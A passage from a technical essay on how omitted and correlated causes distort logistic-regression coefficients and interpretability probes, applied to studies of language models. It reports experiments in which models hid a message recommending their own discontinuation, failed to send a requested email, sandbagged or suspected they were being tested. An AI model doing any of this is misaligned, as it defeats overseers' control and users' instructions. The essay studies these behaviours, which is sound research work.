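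Errors in the inputs also shrink weights, even in a linear regression. In Ting's formula for a single input, the slope is multiplied by 1/(1 + the error variance divided by the true variance), so errors with the same variance as the true input halve it. Ting found the same shrinkage in a small neural network, and neither more data nor a different penalty helped. A probe reads the activation without error, but researchers often want the coefficient of an underlying feature, such as harm, that they have to estimate from the activation. If the estimate is rough, its coefficient will be too small even if the probe omits no cause.

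Because of these influences, we can prove little from the size of a raw weight. A weight of 0.6 for harm could come from a conditional effect of 1 and a strong omitted cause, from an effect of 0.6 with nothing omitted, or from an effect of 0.4 and too few examples. The weight is still the change in this probe's predicted log-odds per unit of harm when its other inputs stay the same. The relative sizes of standardised weights within one behaviour probe are more informative, since omitting an independent cause scales them all about equally. But a penalty, or omitted causes that are correlated with the inputs, can change those ratios too.

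### A test with known causes

Experimenters could measure the attenuation directly in a network whose causes they know. They would train a small transformer to "refuse" or "answer" prompts that contain four independent features, and aim for

log-odds of refusal = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄,

where each feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Changing one feature of the prompt at a time and reading the network's own log-odds would confirm that it had learned this rule. Then they would draw a very large number of answers at a temperature of 1, fit an unpenalised probe to the four features as read from the activations, and hide f₂, f₃ and f₄ from it one after another.

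If the algebra of logistic regression carries over, the weight of f₁ should fall from 1 to 0.85, then 0.74, then 0.67, while its average partial effect stays at 15 percentage points. As a control, the experimenters would hold the other three features constant in the prompts. The weight of f₁ should then return to 1. If it stayed low, something other than omission would be shrinking it.

A second version of the experiment would fit the probe to the whole activation vector. To hide a feature, the experimenters would erase every direction that reveals it from the recorded activations, without changing the network that produced the answers. They could also place the feature at a position the probe doesn't read, then measure how much information about it still reached the probed position.

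The toy transformer that Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues used is nearly suitable for this test. It has four layers and activations of 64 numbers, and it predicts sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probability of each hidden state, which the experimenters can calculate exactly. But the three probabilities cannot vary independently because they add up to one, so the test would need a similar network trained on separate causes.

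In the whole-activation version, the weights would be hard to compare, since f₁ may be spread over many activations. The experimenters could instead raise f₁ by one unit in the prompt and record how much the probe's predicted log-odds change. If that change stays near 1 when f₂ sits at an unread position, the activation already contains most of f₂, and reading the whole vector protects the probe from this omission. If it falls to about 0.85, the probe is missing f₂ completely.

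## Randomised features of the environment: a direct application to language models

Nobody seems to have run that test on a network built for the purpose. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have run a large experiment on finished language models. They chose features of the prompt and the surrounding situation as the causes and set them at random, so the experiment uses no probe. It still uses logistic regression to relate a yes-or-no behaviour to its causes, and it is the closest published work on language models to the randomised trials in which statisticians first studied attenuation.

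### The experiment

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) investigates what makes language models act against the wishes of the people they work for, using 11 test environments that each give a model an opportunity to do so. In one, the model sorts Slack messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. Hiding that message counts as unsanctioned behaviour. In another, a user tells the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. GPT-5 read the transcripts and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

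The researchers varied 12 factors across these environments. Six are "strategic", meaning that they affect what a model could gain by acting against people:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or some other threat
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

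The other six are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult humans, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

For each run, the researchers drew the value of every factor independently of the others. The draws were deliberately uneven. For example, 75% of runs had a goal conflict, and only 15% had an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. Across 23 models they collected 628,653 runs, 21% of which contained unsanctioned behaviour. They then fitted

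log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each c assigns a number to every value of its factor. When a fit covered several models or environments, each combination of the two had its own constant b, but the effects of the factors were the same for all of them.

### What the researchers found

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. The AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports odds ratios of roughly 1.5 for both stated goals and goal conflicts. Where either factor clearly affected a given model in a given environment, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence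 that the models were not strongly driven by consequences.

To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much the strategic ones improved the fit, first on their own and then when added to the other six, and averaged the two improvements. Strategic factors accounted for about half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share did not clearly rise or fall with capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, although individual models varied a lot.

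The researchers warn that they had adjusted the environments until some unsanctioned behaviour appeared, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What random assignment guarantees

Järviniemi and colleagues do not discuss attenuation, so anything their study implies about it has to be inferred from the design and from checks they ran for other reasons.

Because the 12 factors are drawn independently, they do not confound one another, apart from chance imbalances. Runs with a goal conflict contain threats, warnings and dates in about the same proportions as runs without one, so the coefficient of goal conflict does not include the effect of threats. Each factor is also independent of any unrecorded cause that was set separately, such as the wording of a request.

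As in the hypothetical trial, randomising a feature does not determine the size of its coefficient, which still depends on the other covariates in the regression. *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (Freedman, 2008) shows this with a simulated experiment in which treatment raises the success rate from 50% to about 72%, a difference in log-odds of 0.94. The treatment coefficient was 1.13 when the regression included a moderately informative covariate, and about 3 when it included one that completely determined how each treated subject would respond.

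*Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) estimates how much omitted causes shrink the estimated effect in a trial of a drug for liver disease. It takes a regression with five laboratory measurements as the true model of who died. A regression on treatment alone would then give a coefficient about 25% too small. Including just the strongest predictor, blood bilirubin, would reduce the error to about 7%. In a language-model study, a goal conflict corresponds to the drug, and the other details of the environment correspond to the laboratory measurements. The estimated effect of the goal conflict could be too small by a similar amount if the analysis leaves out a detail as important as bilirubin.

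### The causes left out

Omitting causes probably shrank the coefficients in some environments. The researchers varied details specific to each environment for diversity but left them out of the main regression. Some of these details, such as the phrasing of the user's instructions, had practically no effect, but others had large effects. In one environment, the model works as a spam filter and may wrongly discard a security alert, and whether the alert was written in a theatrical style mattered a lot. In another, the model reviews automated decisions, and its instructions on what to escalate mattered a lot. If the researchers drew these details independently of the 12 factors, as the design suggests, omitting them shrinks the coefficients in those environments.

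A third example was accidental. In one environment, a model checks transcripts of its own copies for cheating and recommends whether to deploy those copies. A random seed determined which transcripts it saw. Järviniemi and colleagues believe this seed had a large effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but they did not include the seed in any of their regressions. The seed is unrelated to every factor by construction, so it almost perfectly fits the classical description of an omitted cause.

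The researchers also measured how much of the prompt's effect their regressions missed. For a few pairs of model and environment, they selected some of the configurations already tested and ran each one 29 more times, for a total of 30. Repeated runs make it possible to separate variation caused by the prompt from chance in the model's sampling. Suppose half of all runs contain unsanctioned behaviour. If every configuration produces it in about 15 of its 30 runs, the variation is due to chance, and no regression on features of the prompt could do better than predicting 50% for each run. If half the configurations produce it in all 30 runs and the other half in none, the prompt determines the outcome, and a regression that predicts 50% for each run has missed the prompt's entire effect.

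They expressed the result in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a rate of one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The explainable entropy is the part of the overall uncertainty that disappears once the configuration is known. A regression that included the environment's own details explained about half of the explainable entropy on average, and the main 12-factor regression often explained much less. These figures are rough, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the estimate exceeded 100%, which the researchers attribute to error in estimating the entropy.

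So causes other than the 12 factors, or combinations of the factors that the equation cannot express, account for much of what the prompt determines. The published fractions are compatible with either weak or strong attenuation, because the rescaling factor depends on the absolute strength of the omitted causes and not on their share. Suppose the overall rate is 50%, and the included and omitted causes make normally distributed contributions that add equally to the variance of the log-odds. If each adds 0.25, the included causes explain about half of the explainable entropy, and the rescaling factor is 0.96. If each adds 4, the included causes explain about 40%, and the factor is 0.67.

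### Six factors or twelve

The researchers also ran a check that is close to a direct test of attenuation. They had planned to fit the strategic and non-strategic factors in separate regressions, but instead used a single regression with all 12 factors. Each group's importance, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, hardly differed between the two approaches.

The algebra predicts this. Suppose six omitted factors each have two equally common values and an odds ratio of 1.5. Each adds 0.04 to the variance of the log-odds, and together they shrink the remaining coefficients by less than 4%. With odds ratios of 2, the shrinkage would be 9%. Most of the factors in the study had weaker effects than this when averaged over models, and drawing some values more often than others reduces their variance further. A change of a few per cent would be hard to detect given the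 size of the error bars.

The comparison therefore shows that six of these factors can be left out of the pooled regressions without much harm. The coefficients in the 12-factor regression may still be attenuated, because both versions omit the seed and the theatrical alerts, and any shrinkage from those omissions cancels out of the comparison. The check also used fits to whole groups of models, and the effects on a single model in a single environment can be much stronger.

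### Other influences on the coefficients

Before seeing any data, the researchers assumed that each coefficient came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. This prior pulls coefficients toward zero, like a penalty on large weights. It has little effect when a model has thousands of cases of unsanctioned behaviour, but many models had very few. GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way 678 times in one environment and never in 5,309 runs in the other ten, so those ten environments provide almost no information about its coefficients. The researchers left six models out of their comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors because those models' results largely reflected the prior.

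Estimating a single effect for each feature across all environments and models can also produce a small coefficient. Adding irrelevant material raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and lowered it in Meta's. A shared coefficient averages the two effects and may be close to zero, even though no cause is missing. The average can also depend heavily on one environment. For example, recent Claude models almost always sent the email about computer chips unless there was a goal conflict. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others in which the behaviour was arguably innocent, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

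Errors by the GPT-5 judge would shrink the coefficients as well. The researchers refined its instructions until misclassifications were rare in their test runs.

### Comparing models of different capability

Comparing coefficients between models raises the same problem as comparing them between male and female biochemists, because the regression may leave more variation unexplained for some models than for others. There are two specific reasons to expect this here, neither of which the researchers mention.

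One is how often each model misbehaves. Matthews and Badi simulated a treatment with a true coefficient of 0.5 and left out two other causes. When about half of the outcomes were a "yes", the estimated coefficient was 0.433. It rose to 0.455 when about 85% were, and to 0.488 at about 98%. By symmetry, the same holds at 15% and 2%. In the AI Security Institute's data, five of the six most capable models behaved in an unsanctioned way in fewer than 10% of runs, while the rates in the next-to-lowest capability group ranged from 16% to 48%. If the omitted causes were equally strong for all models, attenuation would be weaker for the more capable ones, and their coefficients would look larger even if they were no more sensitive. In the simulation, this difference is at most 13%. (The overall rates are only a rough guide, because some models misbehaved often in one environment and never in the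 others.)

The other reason is that models react to different things. In 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues scanned for this, the model stated or suspected that it was in a test. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, they found no clear cases outside the Claude family. If such suspicions change behaviour, they add variation for some models only. Goal conflicts made the suspicions more likely, though, so part of their influence belongs to the effect of the goal conflict. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

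Even so, attenuation is a poor explanation for the main reported trend. Attenuation would scale all of a model's coefficients together. But the increase with capability was most consistent for goal conflict and absent for most other factors, and the effect of irrelevant material changed sign between models. The dependence on a few environments is a stronger reason to doubt the trend.

Rescaling affects the comparison between strategic and non-strategic factors less, because a rescaling common to both groups' coefficients cancels out of their ratio, though not out of their difference. The researchers calculated the ratio and the difference for each capability group, and neither showed a strong trend.

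### A factorial study of manipulative prompts

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a fully balanced design. They gave six models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could include any combination of four kinds of pressure: orders to obey, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and a demand to accept the user's version of reality. Every question appeared with all 32 resulting prompts.

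They name average marginal effects as their main target. In a balanced design, these are differences between averages, such as accuracy with and without insults. But their main tables report the coefficients of a logistic regression that pools all the questions and has no term for their difficulty.

Question difficulty is likely to be a very strong omitted cause. Suppose a model has log-odds of 3 of answering correctly on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, and an insult lowers the log-odds by 1 on every question. Average accuracy falls from 61% to 50%. The pooled regression gives the insult a coefficient of −0.45, less than half its effect on any single question. An and colleagues adjusted their error bars because answers to the same question are related, but as they note, this doesn't change the coefficients.

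They found that a demand to accept the user's reality usually made models less accurate and more likely to accept a wrong answer the user suggested. They also concluded that more advanced models are sometimes easier to manipulate. Attenuation can't explain some of the differences they found between models, because the effects have opposite signs. Orders to obey made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more accurate, but GPT-5 and the three open-weight Qwen3 models less accurate.

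Comparisons of coefficient size are less secure. For accuracy, Qwen3-32B's coefficients were smaller than Qwen3-8B's: 0.70 times as large for the system prompt, 0.56 for orders to obey and 0.76 for the demand about reality. The larger model may resist pressure better, but the three ratios are similar enough that some of the difference could come from questions varying more in difficulty for that model. Average changes in accuracy would not settle this, because they also depend on how many questions are near the point where pressure can change the answer. A regression with a separate constant for each question, or with a distribution of constants, would address the question more directly.

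The coefficients are not comparable with those of Järviniemi and colleagues either, because An and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.2 and Järviniemi and colleagues at 1. If a single token decides the answer, the lower temperature makes the log-odds for each question five times as large. This increases both the effect of pressure and the differences in difficulty between questions, and the larger differences in difficulty increase the attenuation in the pooled regression.

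### Estimating the rescaling factor from the public data

Järviniemi and colleagues have published their code and transcripts, which should make it possible to measure attenuation in a real language model. The runs of gpt-oss-120b in the transcript-checking environment are a good place to start. Of these 4,825 runs, 65% show unsanctioned behaviour, and the random seed is a strong omitted cause. Nine of the 12 factors vary in this environment.

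An analyst would first fit a logistic regression on the nine factors, with a prior too weak to affect the estimates noticeably. She would then fit it again with the seed included and plot the first set of coefficients against the second. If the points lie near a straight line through zero, its slope is the factor by which omitting the seed rescales the coefficients. For example, if the seed shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, the slope should be about 0.77. Both fits use the same runs, so much of the sampling error cancels.

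If there are many seeds with only a few runs each, giving every seed its own constant would make the coefficients too large. A better approach would be to treat the constants as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its spread. The transcripts would also have to record the seed, or at least enough information to work out which transcripts the model saw.

The seed is only one omitted cause. Analysts can use repeated runs to measure the combined strength of everything else that the prompt determines, including causes that nobody has thought of. To do this, they add a normally distributed constant for each configuration to the regression. The variance of these constants, v, gives a rescaling factor of about 1/√(1 + v/3.29). Calculating v directly from the observed rates would overstate it, because with 30 runs and a rate near one half, chance alone gives the log-odds of a configuration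 a variance of about 0.13. If the published data do not include the repeated runs, researchers can generate new ones, since the weights of gpt-oss-120b are public.

Interactions between factors that the equation cannot express would also increase v. The researchers tested only a few such interactions and found none significant. The analyst could add the most plausible interactions to the regression and see how far v falls.

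Two checks would show whether omitting the seed is why the coefficients shrink. If so, the coefficients among runs with the same seed should be close to those from the regression that includes the seed. Switching a factor on should also change the average predicted probability of unsanctioned behaviour by nearly the same amount whether or not the regression includes the seed. Freedman proves that, in a large randomised experiment, averaging a logistic regression's predictions with treatment switched on, and again with it switched off, recovers the overall success rates with and without treatment, even if the regression has the wrong form.

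*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the research team, proposes judging such models by how well they predict behaviour in new environments, which provides a third check. If the omitted causes vary more in the new environment than in the old ones, the predictions should be too extreme, as with the company's refusal probe.

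## Correlated internal causes: whether probes understate or overstate influence

The AI Security Institute's researchers drew each of the 12 factors in their experiment at random, so the factors were uncorrelated. A network's internal features, however, all come from the same prompt, so they tend to rise and fall together. If harmful requests are often rude, for example, a feature for harm will vary with a feature for rudeness. The network also creates correlations by computing some features from others and copying information between token positions.

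An omitted feature that affects the behaviour will therefore usually both add noise, which shrinks the probe's weight, and confound the estimate, which can move the weight in either direction.

### How the two errors combine

The arithmetic is exact in a probit model. Suppose the probability of refusal is Φ(f₁ + 2f₂), where harm (f₁) and strictness (f₂) are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of r. When f₁ rises by one unit, f₂ rises by r on average, and the part of f₂ that f₁ does not predict has a variance of 1 − r². A probe on f₁ alone then has a weight of

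(1 + 2r) / √(1 + 4(1 − r²)).

The numerator is the coefficient a linear regression on the hidden score would give, including the confounding. Dividing by the square root is the attenuation. The correct weight, with strictness held fixed, is 1 in every row of this table:

| Correlation of f₁ and f₂ | Weight with confounding only | Rescaling factor | Weight in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.64 | −0.38 |
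| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 1.66 |

At a correlation of 0.5, confounding doubles the weight and attenuation halves it, so the probe's estimate happens to be correct. Above 0.5, the probe overstates the effect of harm, and below −0.5 it gives the effect the wrong sign. Attenuation is strongest when the features are uncorrelated, because a correlated f₁ carries some of the information about f₂, leaving less of f₂ as noise.

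Each omitted cause adds its own term to the numerator, and these terms can cancel or add up. For a feature picked at random, we could not say in advance whether the weight will be too large or too small. But researchers usually pick features because they vary strongly with the behaviour. This favours features whose correlated omitted causes push the behaviour in the same direction as the feature does, so we should expect overstatement to be more common among the features researchers study.

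### Three reasons why a probe and an intervention disagree

Testing this requires a list of internal features and a way to change them one at a time. Researchers often get both from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength, which is zero on most tokens. Researchers look for features whose strength varies with a behaviour, then steer with those features or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen examine how well a feature's association with a behaviour predicts the effect of steering with it or ablating it.

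They write H for the activations at all token positions after the first, F(H) for the model's output and Δ(H) for the edit. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each number in H. The first-order effect of the edit is

α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H).

This is the change in output that the edit would cause if the output responded to it in a straight line.

The probe works from natural prompts alone. It is a least-squares regression of the output on a feature's score, which is the component of the last token's activation along the feature's direction. If β is the slope of this regression, the probe-implied change is

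ρ = β × (average change that the edit makes to the score).

Steering by one unit at the last token raises the score by 1, so ρ is then β itself. Guo, Li and Chen prove that the gap between the two quantities always splits into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e.

The omitted-variable term, c, corresponds to confounding. When a feature's score is one unit higher on natural prompts, other parts of the activation usually differ too. If v is the average difference across the whole activation (the probe's pattern), u is the edit and γ is the average gradient, then c = (v − u)·γ.

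In their example, an activation has two entries that are always equal, H = (X, X), and later layers use only the second, so the output is x₂. A probe on x₁ has a slope of 1 because x₁ always equals the output. But raising x₁ alone doesn't change the output, so the true effect is 0. In the formula, v is (1, 1), u is (1, 0) and γ is (0, 1), which gives c = 1, the entire gap between the probe's slope and the true effect.

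We can make the error go the other way by changing what the later layers compute:

| Output | Slope of a probe on x₁ | Effect of raising x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ − 0.5·x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ − 2·x₂ | −1 | 1 |

The example also shows why better statistics cannot solve the problem. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal on every natural prompt, a network that outputs a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ behaves the same on those prompts whatever the value of a. The effect of raising x₁ alone is a, which could be any number. Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version. If the average edit moves the activation in a direction in which natural prompts do not vary, data from those prompts do not determine the edit's effect without further assumptions about how the network responds. In their tests, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which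 the compared prompts differed. However, each group had at most eleven prompts, and larger groups would cover more directions.

The second term, s, is called the Stein residual. It comes from curvature and measures how far the slope across prompts is from the average of the network's local slopes. For instance, suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the output is x³. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both of them, so the probe understates the local effect. The residual is zero if the output is linear or, by Stein's lemma, if the activations are normally distributed.

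The last term, e, matters for ablation because ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature is stronger. If the network is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong result. Suppose x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the output is x²/4, and ablation sets x to zero. The edit is −x and the gradient is x/2, so α is −1, while the probe-implied change is −0.5.

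In this last example, the probe is more accurate than the gradient. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, so the average change is −0.5, as the probe implies. A first-order effect is an approximation, so researchers have to check it against real interventions.

### Four models and their autoencoders

Guo, Li and Chen tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features with a statistical importance test on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. There they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise most of a typical probe coefficient would have reflected differences in answer and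 prompt length.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of feature and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Median steering effect as a share of the probe coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Pairs with an ablation effect that the probe misses | 37% | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Correct sign for single ablations, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign for single ablations, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

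The typical probe coefficient was thus 22 to 36 times as large as the first-order effect of steering. Noise contributes to this gap, because a slope estimated from few prompts is often large by chance. But if the true coefficients had equalled the effects, noise alone would have produced median shares of 7% to 23%, well above the observed shares.

The researchers also tested a second set of features, chosen for their large probe coefficients. Across both sets, the difference between the probe coefficient and the measured effect was statistically significant in 404 cases, and the coefficient was larger in 402 of them. In the second set, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects of small steering steps. This fits the expectation that choosing features by their association with the output favours overstatement, although those coefficients may be large for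 other reasons too.

Confounding explains only part of the gap. In the typical case, the omitted-variable term was 41% to 59% as large as the probe coefficient, and the curvature term was 58% to 92% as large. A rough estimate suggests that other directions in the activation predict about 99% of the variation in a typical feature's score, so confounding could be large. When the researchers added the feature's scores at other token positions to the probe, the coefficient at the last position changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, which attenuation cannot cause.

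The probe coefficient and the steering effect often had opposite signs, but noise could explain much of this. Among the 221 cases where both differed significantly from zero, 49 had opposite signs.

Nearly all of the ablation effects that the probe missed came from features that are never active at the last token. The probe reads only that position, so the change it implies for these features is exactly zero. Probes that read the average over all positions missed at most 2% of effects, but still overstated the rest. The missed effects also explain why the probe got the sign right less than half the time, since the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

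The gradient's predictions were almost perfect for small steering steps. This mainly confirms that the calculation was correct, since a gradient describes small steps by definition. They remained fairly accurate for steps as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, they were off by more than half for most of the features from the importance test.

Choosing features by their rank in the importance test can miss ones that have a larger effect when ablated. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature changed this to 0.353, whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

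The regression was linear and its target continuous, so these results show the effects of confounding, curvature and unread positions without any logistic shrinkage. They therefore do not show how much attenuation there is in probes.

"Overstatement" is also measured against an edit that changes one direction and nothing else. In the example with H = (X, X), a prompt change that raises X raises both entries, and the output rises by 1, as the probe predicts. The probe's coefficient may predict the effects of such natural changes well even if it predicts the effects of steering poorly.

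### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

Attenuation leaves a probe's direction unchanged, so if that direction works poorly for steering, something else must be responsible. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a range of directions

w(λ) proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of class means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that takes account of the correlations between activations, as a probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

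The experiments used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Since any strong push changes the output, the experiments compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that read the concept best were close to the probe end of the range. These directions ranked a positive example above a negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

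For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But that test used longer texts for the probe than for steering. When the researchers used the same texts for both, the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best range for steering either coincided with the best range for reading or lay further towards the difference of means. The 60 results are far from independent, because they come from only three models and two concepts. They calculated their directions from a formula instead of training probes, and a trained logistic probe can point in a different direction.

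Tiwari and colleagues listed the individual autoencoder features that best matched the direction of a truth probe, and those to which Gemma's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. The top 100 features on each list included 12 in common, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

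Some of that difference comes from scale, since the researchers made the first list without considering how active each feature was. When they took activity into account, the features they selected from the probe changed 17.6% of the answers.

If probes put weight on directions that merely vary with the concept, forbidding those directions should improve steering without much loss of accuracy. Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four models in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026). They used gradients to find the 128 directions to which each model's output was most sensitive, and trained linear probes that could use only those. A language model graded the steered text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept.

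| Model | Median improvement in steering score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The restricted probes classified 90.4% of the texts correctly, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. So most of the information the ordinary probes used was also available in directions that affect the output. The restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, which needs no gradients.

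Shafran and Geva also found that a direction's effect depends heavily on context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", they estimated that adding the direction for green at the word "green" would raise the probability of "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last word, although the output is more sensitive to changes at the last word. In other contexts, a concept's own direction made the concept less likely to appear. A single coefficient for a feature is an average over such contexts, and the average can be small even if the effect in each context is large.

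### Cues in the text

A correlated cue can also make a whole probe look better than it is. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Sometimes the text itself reveals such a behaviour, for example when the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its reasoning. When the researchers removed those tokens from what the probes read, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. (AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the positive example higher, so 0.5 is chance.)

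*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* also tests probes on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, so without the textual evidence the probe did barely better than chance.

A probe that detects an instruction to sandbag is detecting a real cause of sandbagging. It would be a mistake to credit the probe's success to an internal sandbagging feature that only varies with the instruction. Such a feature would get a large weight in a probe that left out the instruction, even if it had no effect of its own. These results concern accuracy rather than the size of weights, so they support the argument about confounding only indirectly.

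A simple safeguard is to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only surface features. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank conflicting instructions, reports a peak score of 0.97 for one kind of probe, only 17 points higher than surface features alone can explain. The study found probe directions in three ways, and all three separated the classes cleanly. But the average cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.02 to 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Good separation therefore left the direction largely undetermined, as in the example with two equal entries.

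Researchers can also control for correlated features that they have labelled. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does this by predicting activations from a list of features, rather than features from activations, but describes its method as observational. The method cannot adjust for a feature that is not on the list.

### Separating attenuation from confounding

The evidence suggests that probes on a single feature overstate its influence, and attenuation would have to be extreme to reverse this. If a logistic probe had the same 22-fold overstatement as the typical feature in GPT-2, its weight would still be about seven times too large after the two-thirds reduction from leaving out a hundred weak causes.

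We know less about probes that read a whole activation. The omitted-variable term disappears if a probe reads every entry at every position and has enough examples to tell the entries apart. A probe that reads only one position avoids confounding by other features at that position, but not by features at other positions. Researchers rarely have enough examples, though, and a penalty on large weights can bring back some of the confounding.

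Sociologists can separate the two errors when they have measured the omitted cause. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, fit an extra regression on the included cause and the part of the omitted cause that the included one does not predict. This regression has the same noise as the full regression, so the two sets of coefficients are on the same scale.

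In the refusal example with a correlation of 0.5, harm has a weight of 1 both in the probe on harm alone and in the probe on harm and strictness. If we add to the harm-only probe just the part of strictness that harm does not predict, the weight of harm rises to 2 because this removes the attenuation. If we add all of strictness instead, the weight returns to 1 because this also removes the confounding.

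Kohler, Karlson and Holm describe a program for this comparison. But Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, show that the comparison isolates confounding of the conditional effect only if the variables do not interact. It also fails if two features always move together, because neither then has any variation of its own to add to the model.

In a network, researchers can also change the feature themselves. They would first fit a probe for harm on natural prompts, then overwrite the harm feature in each activation with a random number and fit the probe again. This removes the confounding if the edit changes only harm, but the attenuation remains, as in a randomised trial.

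To remove the attenuation, they would replace the yes-or-no outcome with the score that the network computes for refusal before it samples an answer. (In a logistic model this is the log-odds.) Doing both gives four estimates. For the probit example with a correlation of 0.8, they are:

| | Linear regression on the network's own score | Probe on sampled yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as it occurs in natural prompts | 2.6 | 1.66 |
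| Harm set at random | 1 | 0.45 |

Attenuation causes the difference between the columns, and confounding causes the difference between the rows in the first column. The ordinary probe, at the top right, overstates the effect by two thirds, while the probe with randomised harm understates it by more than half. Only the estimate at the bottom left is correct.

Guo, Li and Chen's data nearly fill the first column, but they use log-probabilities instead of log-odds and steering steps instead of random values. To fill the second column, someone would need to sample answers from the same models, with and without the edits, and fit logistic probes to predict whether each answer was correct.

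## Feature attributions when some causes are not among the features

A probe learns from recorded answers, so it can miss any cause that its inputs leave out. Feature attribution methods can usually change parts of the input, run the network again and divide the change in output among those parts. Whether omitted causes can distort the resulting scores depends on what the scores are meant to explain.

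### Explaining a function or explaining the world

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are a fixed function of the prompt, so an attribution that covers every token of the prompt omits no cause of them. If a researcher scores only the user's message and leaves the operator's instructions unchanged, each score describes the effect of the user's words conditional on those instructions. Holding the instructions fixed does not shrink this effect, though it may differ under other instructions.

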